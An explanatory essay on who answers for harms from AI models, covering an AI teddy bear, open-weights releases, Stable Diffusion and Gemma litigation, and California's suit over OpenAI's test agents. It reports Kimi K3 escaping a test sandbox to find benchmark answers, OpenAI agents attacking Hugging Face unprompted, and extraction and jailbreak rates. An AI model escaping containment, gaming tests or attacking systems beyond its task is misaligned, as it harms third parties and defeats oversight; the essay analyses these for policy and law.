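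The tests show that the bear's safeguards failed under fairly simple questioning. But the testers were adults who sometimes pressed the bear on a subject, and its answers varied, so the results don't show how often a child would hear such things. The report doesn't describe any child harmed by the bear.

Two rival toys did better. Curio's stuffed rocket, also called Grok but unrelated to xAI's model, often said that it wasn't sure and changed the subject. Miko 3, a small robot, usually told the testers to ask a grown-up. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy may use a model from the same family as the bear's. If so, Curio's own safeguards probably account for much of the difference between the two toys. But Murray and colleagues could not establish which models the rival toys used, and Miko 3 remembered little from one question to the next, which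 made its conversations less likely to escalate. Unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have built strong safeguards.

Before publication, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe". It also said that it offers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not tell whether toymakers had to use the tools. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it let other companies put its models into toys for them.

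OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took all its products off sale. The company resumed sales later in November after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's website now offered owners two versions of GPT-5.1. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, FoloToy stated on its site that Kumma ran on Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

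It is still unclear what the suspension achieved. OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have been lying, opened an account under another name, or used OpenAI's open weights. A reseller could also have supplied the model. The bear's improvement could have come from a new model, a new prompt or a new filter, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

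PIRG also tested how easily a new toymaker could sign up with AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Anthropic's was one of the three, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, so its questions did not stop the testers. Google bans the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Some of those sellers may have been lying, but the ban did not stop them from advertising Google's model.

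### What each company knew and could have prevented

The table compares the companies in the three cases. The entries for Google rest on Garcia's allegations, which no court tested.

| Company | What it knew or could have learned | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Its own fare rules | Check the chatbot's answers against them |
| FoloToy | It was selling a soft toy, and GPT-4o answered by default | Test long conversations, restrict the topics, add a filter |
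| OpenAI | Children might hear sexual content, a risk its policy named | Ask customers about their audience, require filters for toys, suspend sooner |
| Google | Its own research had found dangers in LaMDA | Refuse the tailored services or insist on safeguards |

FoloToy has the weakest excuse because it knew children would use the bear and could have found the problem with a few hours of testing. In a letter that the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) published in February, two senators asked FoloToy why its safeguards had failed and what it had done to adapt the models for children.

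OpenAI's position depends more on timing. Before November, it could say it had thousands of customers and FoloToy had broken the rules. That is a reasonable defence against blame for one bear, but a poor excuse for not asking customers on a sign-up form whether they were making toys. OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help prevent its services from being used to harm minors. Either they missed the testers' conversations or nobody acted on the results before PIRG published its report. After the report, OpenAI knew that a toymaker's safeguards could fail badly, so it would be much harder for the company to call the next such failure unforeseeable.

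If a bear like Kumma injured a child, the family might sue both companies, regardless of the contract between them. FoloToy's carelessness would be easier to prove, but an American family would have to sue in Singapore or persuade a court at home to hear the case, and a maker of $99 toys might not be able to pay. OpenAI could pay, but the family would have to prove that GPT-4o was defective, that OpenAI had helped design the bear, or that it had been careless in supplying a toymaker it had never vetted.

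## Who answers once the model's weights are public?

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because its teddy bear sent queries to OpenAI's servers. A toymaker that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has no account for the developer to suspend.

When M's developer publishes the weights, it can't see the prompts people enter into their copies or the output they get. It can correct the dangerous dose in a new version, but it can't take back the old version or make anyone install the new one. Google could remove its open-weights model Gemma from its AI Studio website, for example, but not from the computers of people who had downloaded it. Anyone with a copy can also weaken the safeguards the developer trained into the model, or add better ones.

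Control over a model can pass to others within hours of its weights being published. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, and OpenRouter was offering K3 from seven providers the same day (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox (a closed computing environment) and finding a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot could respond on its own service, but every other host would have to decide separately what to do.

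The developer's responsibility therefore rests mainly on what it did before the release: how it trained and tested the model, what it wrote in the documentation, and whether it should have published the weights at all. Afterwards it can still issue warnings and corrected versions. Buytaert (2026) describes in *Responsibility follows control* how this works for Drupal, the open-source website software he founded. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. A model developer could do the same, but its users would have more work, because correcting M might mean replacing its weights, and everyone who had fine-tuned the old version would have to fine-tune the new one.

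### Who takes over control

Control passes from the developer to several other parties. The table shows what each party controls and what would suggest it was responsible if a copy of M doubled the painkiller dose.

| Party | What it controls | What would point to its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, documentation, the decision to release | M gives the dose exactly as published |
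| Repository that stores the files | Information about a model's origin, checks on files, removal | It keeps offering the model after credible warnings |
| Host that runs the model for others | Software, settings, filters, accounts | The dose appears only on its service |
| Fine-tuner | Further training, documentation of the new version | The dose appears only after fine-tuning |
| App maker | Audience, system prompt, retrieval, human review | It offers medical advice that nobody has checked |
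| Private user | Everything on the user's own machine | The user removed a safeguard that would have stopped the answer |

Often more than one row will apply. Suppose that the small firm's medical version of M doubles the dose. Because both sets of weights are public, an investigator can put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned version many times. If only the fine-tuned version makes the mistake, the firm introduced it. If both do, the firm inherited the mistake, but a company that offers a medical model should have tested it on common doses. (Lineage tests can help if the firm hides where its model came from.)

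Open weights therefore make it easier to find the cause of a harmful answer, but they can also make compensation harder to get. The fine-tuner may be anonymous, and there may be no app maker or host. A person who ran M at home and followed its advice might have nobody to sue except the developer.

### The tool-maker argument

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, thinks the law usually shouldn't target the developer. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard argues that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody uses it harmfully, any more than the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. If creators were liable for such uses, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to create general tools. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.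 On this view, regulation should apply to the pharmacy chain rather than to M's developer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a technical version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Whether an answer is safe depends on who is asking and why, and a model often lacks that information. A toxicologist and a person in crisis might ask for the fatal dose of a painkiller in the same words. The developer of an app built on the model may know more, for instance that all its users work in a hospital. According to the essay, people still believe that safety is a property of the model because it would be convenient if true, since companies could then determine confidently whether a model was safe enough to release.

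Some readers of AI Snake Oil thought the essay went too far. One pointed out that it treats two claims as one: that a model's properties can't guarantee safety, and that they can't create danger. The first is convincing, but M is a counterexample to the second, because its answer of twice the safe dose is wrong for both the toxicologist and the patient. Another reader, who teaches law, observed that societies regulate how safe aircraft and medicines are in normal use, even though people can misuse those too.

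The calculator comparison has the same limit. Nobody blames a calculator's maker when a fraudster uses it to prepare false accounts, but the maker should answer for a calculator that adds wrongly. Howard's argument is strong when someone deliberately misuses M and much weaker when M gives a false answer to an honest question. It also sets the standard too high, because negligence law requires only reasonable care, which a developer can take without being able to rule out all harm.

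Critics of open release say that publishing the weights has foreseeable results, and that a developer that knows some people will strip out the safeguards can't later excuse itself by saying it had no control, because it chose to give that control up. Buytaert favours open weights but calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting them. He warns that once the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model are public, nobody may get another real chance to prevent a catastrophe.

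Buytaert also mentions that many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though the customer did the harm. The analogy only partly supports the critics, because a bartender can see that the customer is drunk, while a developer can't see who is downloading M. A developer's position is closer to the bartender's if its own tests have shown that the model is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

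Foreseeable misuse alone can't determine who is responsible, because people also foreseeably misuse browsers and word processors. The critics need a way to distinguish a dangerous release from an ordinary one, and the usual test is how much risk the release adds.

### How much risk does a release add?

Added risk, often called marginal risk, is the danger a release creates beyond what already exists from search engines, other software and existing models. If this risk is close to zero, withholding the model would protect almost nobody, which favours Howard's argument. If the release gives people a dangerous ability they could not otherwise get, the critics have the better case.

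Buytaert builds a two-part test on this idea. A government should block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second part matters because people might download a similar model from another country. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open model crossing this threshold, though he expected one eventually would.

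OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the most detailed attempt by a developer to measure added risk. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI simulated a skilled, well-funded attacker by training private versions of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests and perform as well as possible in biology or hacking. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI invited the evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled most urgent.

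OpenAI then compared the altered model with open models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model came close to it without any such training. This was a demanding test for the existing models, because OpenAI let only its own model search the web on a set of questions about creating biological threats. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss added little biological risk in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods and cheaper computing.

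OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss with a DeepSeek model, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. This also shows a problem with using added risk as a standard. Every dangerous model that one company releases makes the next company's release look less significant, so a long series of releases could greatly increase the danger even if each one added only a little.

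The answer also depends on which existing models count. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot released the weights. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Another was a simulated attack on a company network:

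| Model | Score on browser attacks | Average steps completed on the network, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June 2026 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Best closed US models | Well above K3 | 28.5 |

K3 added no new ability beyond those of the closed American models, but it was a clear advance on the best open model, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison with the open model is fairer for most attackers, because the institutes tested the American models with safeguards off, whereas the public gets them with safeguards on, through accounts that the company can monitor and close.

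Added risk is more useful for deciding whether to allow a release than for deciding who is responsible for harm afterwards. Excusing harm because the release added little risk resembles saying that someone else would have done it anyway, an excuse Thompson rejected. One reader of AI Snake Oil similarly objected that a company should not make its product as unsafe as whatever is already on the internet. Nor does added risk excuse the harm to the customer who took too many painkillers, because that customer followed M's advice, even though other models may give bad advice too.

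### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months after the government test of K3, Moonshot tried to reduce the added risk of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It launched the model in its apps and through its API on 23 October 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were public by 5 November.

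Moonshot used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the released model, K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the cuts. The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would have had without the cuts.

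The reduction looks more important when measured as added risk. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The cuts left K3.1 Pro slightly worse at these attacks than V4.1-Flash, when it would otherwise have been better. By this one measure, Moonshot met its aim, but partly because DeepSeek had already released a strong model, which again shows the weakness of the standard.

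Leaving material out of training is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because removing a refusal only recovers an ability the model already has, and an ability it never learned has to be trained in. But everyone then loses the ability, including people who want to find and fix flaws in their own software, a use Moonshot cites as a benefit of open weights. A closed developer can keep the ability in its model and offer it only to customers it has checked.

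### What OpenAI leaves to the deployer

Most companies that download a model want to build an ordinary product, and the safeguards they need are more mundane. OpenAI warns that some of them will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its API and apps. It calls the gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because others will build the systems that use the model.

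The card also reports tests in which gpt-oss-120b did worse than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. When users tried to extract the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept it secret in 83.2 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 99.3 per cent. When users tried to make the model disobey the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept following it in 78 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 91.7 per cent. The two models resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. But OpenAI concludes that a company using gpt-oss may be less able to use the system prompt to prevent jailbreaks than OpenAI is with o4-mini. Companies can make up for this by fine-tuning the model to resist the attacks they encounter.

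A pharmacy would also need to know that, without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2 per cent of the questions wrongly in a test of short factual questions. The figure for o4-mini was 75 per cent, so the problem is not unique to the open model. OpenAI notes that looking information up tends to reduce such errors, so the pharmacy would need a reliable database of leaflets. OpenAI also says in the card that the models do not replace a medical professional and are not for diagnosis or treatment.

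These warnings move some responsibility to the deployer. A pharmacy chain that read them and added no safeguards would have little excuse if the model gave a customer the wrong dose. But the same card reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches one of OpenAI's best closed models on realistic health conversations, and suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not foresee medical use. The warnings also may not reach the deployer, because a fine-tuner may post a new version without them.

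### What licences forbid

A developer can also attach conditions to the weights through a licence. Some use "responsible AI" licences, which ban particular uses. The image model Stable Diffusion first appeared under one whose banned uses include exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive software licence, and added a separate usage policy.

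Moonshot's licences have grown stricter, but mainly about money. Its licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025 required very large products to display the model's name, as Willison recounts. The K3 licence from Moonshot AI keeps that rule and adds another. A company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. On harmful uses, the licence says only that people must obey the law. (Moonshot calls these models "open weight" and not "open source", a distinction that can matter for exemptions in EU law.)

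The K3 licence also disclaims all liability for the software and its output, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. This disclaimer may protect Moonshot against a company that downloads K3 and loses money. But, like the terms of an API contract, it would not normally stop that company's customers from suing Moonshot.

Licences may protect a developer's income better than they protect the public. Public examples of a developer enforcing a ban on harmful use are hard to find, and Partnership on AI, which recommends responsible AI licences, concedes that enforcing them may be difficult. The developer would have to discover what someone is doing on a private machine, identify that person and sue, perhaps in another country. Even if it won, the downloaded copy would still work. Moonshot's commercial terms should be easier to enforce, because a large company that sells access to K3 has to advertise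 it.

### Stable Diffusion, from university to hosted service

The history of Stable Diffusion shows how several organisations can share one open model and its name. The English High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025) traces that history in detail.

Stable Diffusion was developed from work by CompVis, a research group at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, with a researcher from the company Runway. CompVis published an earlier image model in December 2021. Stability AI, a London start-up, then gave the researchers access to its rented computing cluster, where they trained the stronger Stable Diffusion on pictures listed by LAION, a German non-profit. Other researchers could get the model from 10 August 2022.

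On 22 August, Stable Diffusion became public through two channels. Anyone could download the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 from CompVis's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face. People could also use version 1.4 on DreamStudio, a website that Stability ran on its own computing system. By October, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, and people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times.

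That autumn one of the lead researchers, Robin Rombach, joined Stability as head of research. In November 2022 the company released version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch, and this time it published the weights on its own pages. A year later it offered version 1.6 as a closed service, without publishing the weights, under almost the same name as the university's open research project of less than two years before.

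Two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, warned in a group chat that someone might generate "horrible things" with the open model, which lacked the service's filters, and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. Stability would then have trouble explaining that its own service would have blocked them. Passos suggested giving the open model a different name, but the model and the service kept the same one. CompVis did call the weights "research artifacts" and advise against using them in products without additional safety mechanisms.

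### How the High Court treated each channel

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability because the developers had trained Stable Diffusion partly on Getty's photographs. The model sometimes put imitations of Getty's watermarks on the pictures it generated. Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had imported it into the United Kingdom. It also kept its trade mark claims over the watermarks.

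The court had to decide who had released version 1. Getty argued that Stability had paid for the computing, called the model "ours" in emails, announced the launch and linked to the download pages. Smith found that this showed collaboration, but that CompVis had released the weights on pages it controlled. By linking to those pages, Stability had merely told people where to find the weights. Stability's help with development was not enough to make it responsible either, because Getty had expressly given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable for what the researchers did.

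The same model therefore led to different results depending on how people reached it:

| Channel | Who made the model available | Result for Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 downloaded from CompVis's pages | CompVis | Not responsible for the release or for watermarks produced this way |
| Version 1 through DreamStudio or the API | Stability, as it accepted | Open to trade mark claims, but no import, because users downloaded nothing |
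| Later versions downloaded from Stability's pages | Stability | Downloads in the UK counted as imports, but the weights were not an infringing copy |

The last entry follows the summary in Paul, Weiss's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The copyright claim failed because the weights did not contain Getty's pictures when they entered the UK. If the weights had counted as an infringing copy, Stability could have been liable for downloads from its own pages, but would not have been liable for downloads from CompVis's pages.

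Getty won only narrowly on trade marks, for old model versions in the 1 and 2 series, according to the law firm CMS in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability had argued that users produced any watermarks that appeared, so the company was not legally responsible. That defence failed for the watermarks on which Getty won. A person with a downloaded copy of version 1.4 could have produced the same watermark as a DreamStudio user, but Stability could be liable only for the DreamStudio user's watermark.

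The ruling is a limited guide to other kinds of harm. It concerns intellectual property, where English law is strict about who committed the infringing act, and Getty chose not to claim joint liability, which was the most obvious way to connect Stability with the downloads. A court dealing with a physical injury might give more weight to the fact that a company had paid for a model's training and publicised its release.

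In December 2025, the judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025) allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had previously considered for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Getty's appeal was still pending in mid-2026, according to the case summary *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The judge also noted that all versions of the relevant models had been retired, but retiring them could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

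## Who answers for models released for research or still being tested?

Developers often describe a model as intended for research, as CompVis did with Stable Diffusion, or only for other developers. If the model harms a member of the public, the developer can argue that this person should never have been using it. A model still being tested raises a harder problem, because it can do damage before anyone has released or labelled it.

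In November 2022, Meta published Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, with a website where anyone could try it. Scientists soon showed it writing fluent articles full of false claims and invented references. Meta closed the website after three days but left the weights available to researchers.

### Gemma in Google AI Studio

In 2025 people could download Google's Gemma models, use them through an API, or try them in AI Studio, a website where developers experiment with Google's models. On 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told a Senate hearing that Gemma had generated a false story in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and she had publicly defended him. A Google vice-president replied that "hallucinations", or things a model makes up, are a known problem that the company is working to reduce.

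The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive with a second example, this time about herself. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma produced a false story of sexual misconduct during a 1987 election campaign. The campaign took place in 1998, and nobody had ever made such an accusation. Gemma also supplied links to supposed news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn asked Google whether the fault lay in the training data, the fine-tuning or the way the model ran. An engineer with the logs could have started to answer that by putting the same question to the model again.

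Google responded on X on 31 October, according to VentureBeat. It said that AI Studio was a tool for developers, that users had to attest that they were developers, and that it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model," it wrote, in the statement carried by TheFly. To prevent confusion, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available through the API. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* reported that developers could also still download the models.

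Google had closed the channel that demanded the least technical skill, which probably did reduce the number of casual users. But apps already built on the weights were unaffected, as Blackburn objected in a second letter, published in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). She wrote that developers had put the weights into hundreds of applications and that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. (The second figure is more likely to be a count of downloads than of people.)

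Blackburn said Google had told her that hallucinations are unavoidable and had distinguished its "consumer products" from its "developer models". She called this an admission. Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot, did not fabricate an accusation when given the same question, so she believed Google knew how to prevent the error and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards.

The comparison is weaker than she suggests. Gemini is a different model with other software around it, a single question is a weak test, and Starbuck alleges that Gemini also produced false claims about him. Still, the comparison makes it harder for Google to treat this particular error as unavoidable.

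### What a label can excuse

A label that tells users what to expect is sometimes enough. A programmer who asks Gemma a leading question to test whether it makes things up won't believe the answer, so nobody's reputation suffers. Suppose M's developer gives the model to a university with a written warning that M's medical advice is untested. If the university lets volunteers follow that advice without a pharmacist checking it, most of the blame moves to the university.

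A person injured by a false accusation is in a different position from the model's users. Blackburn had not accepted any terms of use, and the damage to her would depend on whether other people believed the story. A notice to users can make them less likely to believe it, but it can't count as her consent to the risk.

The label also means little unless the developer restricts access. A developer that sends weights to a few named laboratories can reasonably say that the public was not supposed to have them. That claim is much weaker if visitors need only declare that they are developers, because anyone can do so. Once Google had seen reports of ordinary people using Gemma, it could hardly call that use unforeseeable. It acted quickly after the senator's letter, but did not say how long it had known about that use.

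Researchers need flawed models to study their flaws, and if every research release had to be fit for the public, developers would publish fewer of them. This is mainly a reason to protect access for people who have some use for a raw model. They gain little from having it behind an open chat box, where a stranger is most likely to take the output for an answer.

### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's lawsuit may test how far such a label protects a developer. He sued Google for defamation in Delaware on 22 October 2025, a week before the Senate hearing, citing 22 statements that he says its AI made between August and October. Among other things, the statements falsely claimed that he had a criminal record and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* that Google asked the court to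 dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled.

On 24 July 2026, the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). The judge had to ask only whether Starbuck's claims could possibly succeed, and resolved every doubt in his favour. Starbuck claims that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him, a figure he says came from Google's AI itself. The judge accepted that the figure might be true, but it is poor evidence, since the rest of Starbuck's case is that the same software makes things up. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer discuss Delaware's unusually permissive rules at this stage and why Section 230 does not protect AI companies in such cases.

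The case continues, and no court has found that Google defamed anyone. Google does not claim that the statements are true. For this motion, it also accepted that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide that question.

Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice": that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. His best argument is that he had warned Google. He complained in December 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and says that Google's legal department received two more notices in the summer of 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Google objected that Bard was not today's Gemini. Adams would not disregard the old complaints, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a fault. If that reasoning stands, a developer that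 renames a product will still be treated as knowing what it learned about the model family under the old name.

The ruling distinguishes much less between the channels. For simplicity, the judge calls Bard, Gemini and Gemma "Google AI" and, following the complaint, describes Gemma as a chatbot powered by Gemini. Gemma is in fact a separate set of weights, built with technology it shares with Gemini. The difference should matter later, because a statement from Gemini came through a product Google made for the public, while a statement from Gemma in AI Studio went to someone who had declared that they were a developer. If Gemma was running in another company's app, Google may not have published the statement.

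Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy would stop a reasonable reader from believing the statements. That argument has worked before. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, but only after seeing evidence of which warnings the reader had received. Adams had no such evidence and left the point for later. A "for developers" label is a stronger kind of warning, so Google will probably have to show the same things about it: who saw the label, and whether that person had any reason to take the answer seriously. (The Munich court gave little weight to what users generally know about AI, but it was dealing with a search page open to everyone.)

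### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Galactica and Gemma caused harm when used by people outside the companies that developed them. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI had not released broke into another company.

OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and adds that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

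OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards so that it could measure the full risk. This is a defensible way to test, because a model that refuses half the tasks will look less dangerous than it would be if someone removed its refusals. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss before publishing its weights. But if a developer removes a model's safeguards, everyone else's safety depends on how well the model is isolated and how well people monitor it. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks and, by OpenAI's own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

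Control is easier to establish here than in the pharmacy or teddy bear cases. One company trained the models, chose the test, reduced the safeguards and ran the computers. No deployer wrote a system prompt, and no member of the public asked for anything. OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control, and during an internal test the developer controls nearly all of them. The same principle would let a developer ask how well the victim had secured its own servers, which might reduce the compensation but would not explain why the agents were there.

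### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and describes the attack as one of many. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint does not establish how serious most of them were, and a brief escape that harmed nobody might be counted the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

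The suit rests on two laws, and neither requires a defective product. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI gave customers and the public misleading assurances that it tested models in secure conditions under constant watch. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Cities have used it against smoky factories and blocked roads.

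California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two OpenAI bodies named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for either. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of people who received a misleading assurance. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models is likely to matter more than the fines.

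OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing such behaviour in future.

The first part of that reply is a weak excuse, for the reasons Thompson gave. It is stronger as evidence about reasonable care, because courts look at what comparable companies do, though they can find that a whole industry has been careless. The second part, about what OpenAI did after July, may persuade a judge that some of the orders are no longer necessary, but it doesn't address the claim about earlier assurances.

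Each of California's theories has a gap. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised, so a company that ran the same tests and said nothing about them would be harder to sue. The nuisance claim requires the state to show a danger to the public at large, but Hugging Face is only one company. This is presumably why the state lists other alleged targets in its complaint, including public information websites and a foreign government's health databases, and argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk.

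### Why laws about products fit badly

American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. Hugging Face would not have needed to be OpenAI's customer to sue, since bystanders can also bring claims, as a pedestrian can over a car's faulty brakes. But someone must have put the product on the market, and OpenAI had not sold these models to anyone. There were no instructions or warnings to judge, and no moment when the product left the maker's control.

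The idea of a defect is also hard to apply to models being tested. A model used as a shop assistant would plainly be defective if it attacked other people's computers. In a test of hacking ability, attacking computers is the task, and the fault was that the attack reached real ones. That fault lay in how OpenAI ran the test, and the nearest comparison is a chemical works whose experiment leaks into a river.

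Other parts of the law can deal with activities, but each presents its own difficulty:

- Negligence needs no sale, and an attack is a foreseeable result of testing attackers. But much of the victim's loss may be staff time and lost business, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses.
- Laws against hacking usually require intent. OpenAI did not intend the attack, and a court would have to decide whether the agents' conduct counts as the company's own, as Schneier and Sanders think it should for AI that a company deploys.
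- Strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. But courts apply it sparingly, and most tests of AI models harm nobody.

California's suit would not compensate Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, because the Unfair Competition Law can return money that a company obtained unfairly but does not provide damages. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of the attack. Some members of the European Parliament have called for liability that covers testing, and the intrusion has also drawn a reaction in the US Senate.

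Until recently, OpenAI's own rules also applied mainly at release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capability was deployed. It required safeguards during development only for models at the higher "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to release them. Under the framework, engineers could therefore work on an experimental model with High capability without the safeguards it would need before public use.

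### A review at each step

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for starting checks earlier. Under its proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes it as an aspiration that these documents be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

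OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after California sued, divides a model's life into three stages. It requires one review before the model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The safeguards in the table are OpenAI's. The last column gives the question a useful review would have to answer.

| Stage | Who could be harmed | Main safeguards | Question before the stage begins |
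|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Outsiders, if isolation fails | Isolated test environments | Can the company contain a model this capable? |
| Staff use | The company, and outsiders its systems can reach | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended, close monitoring | Did it stay contained, and did staff notice when it tried not to? |
| Release | Users, business customers and third parties | Protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale | Do the safeguards work outside the company? |

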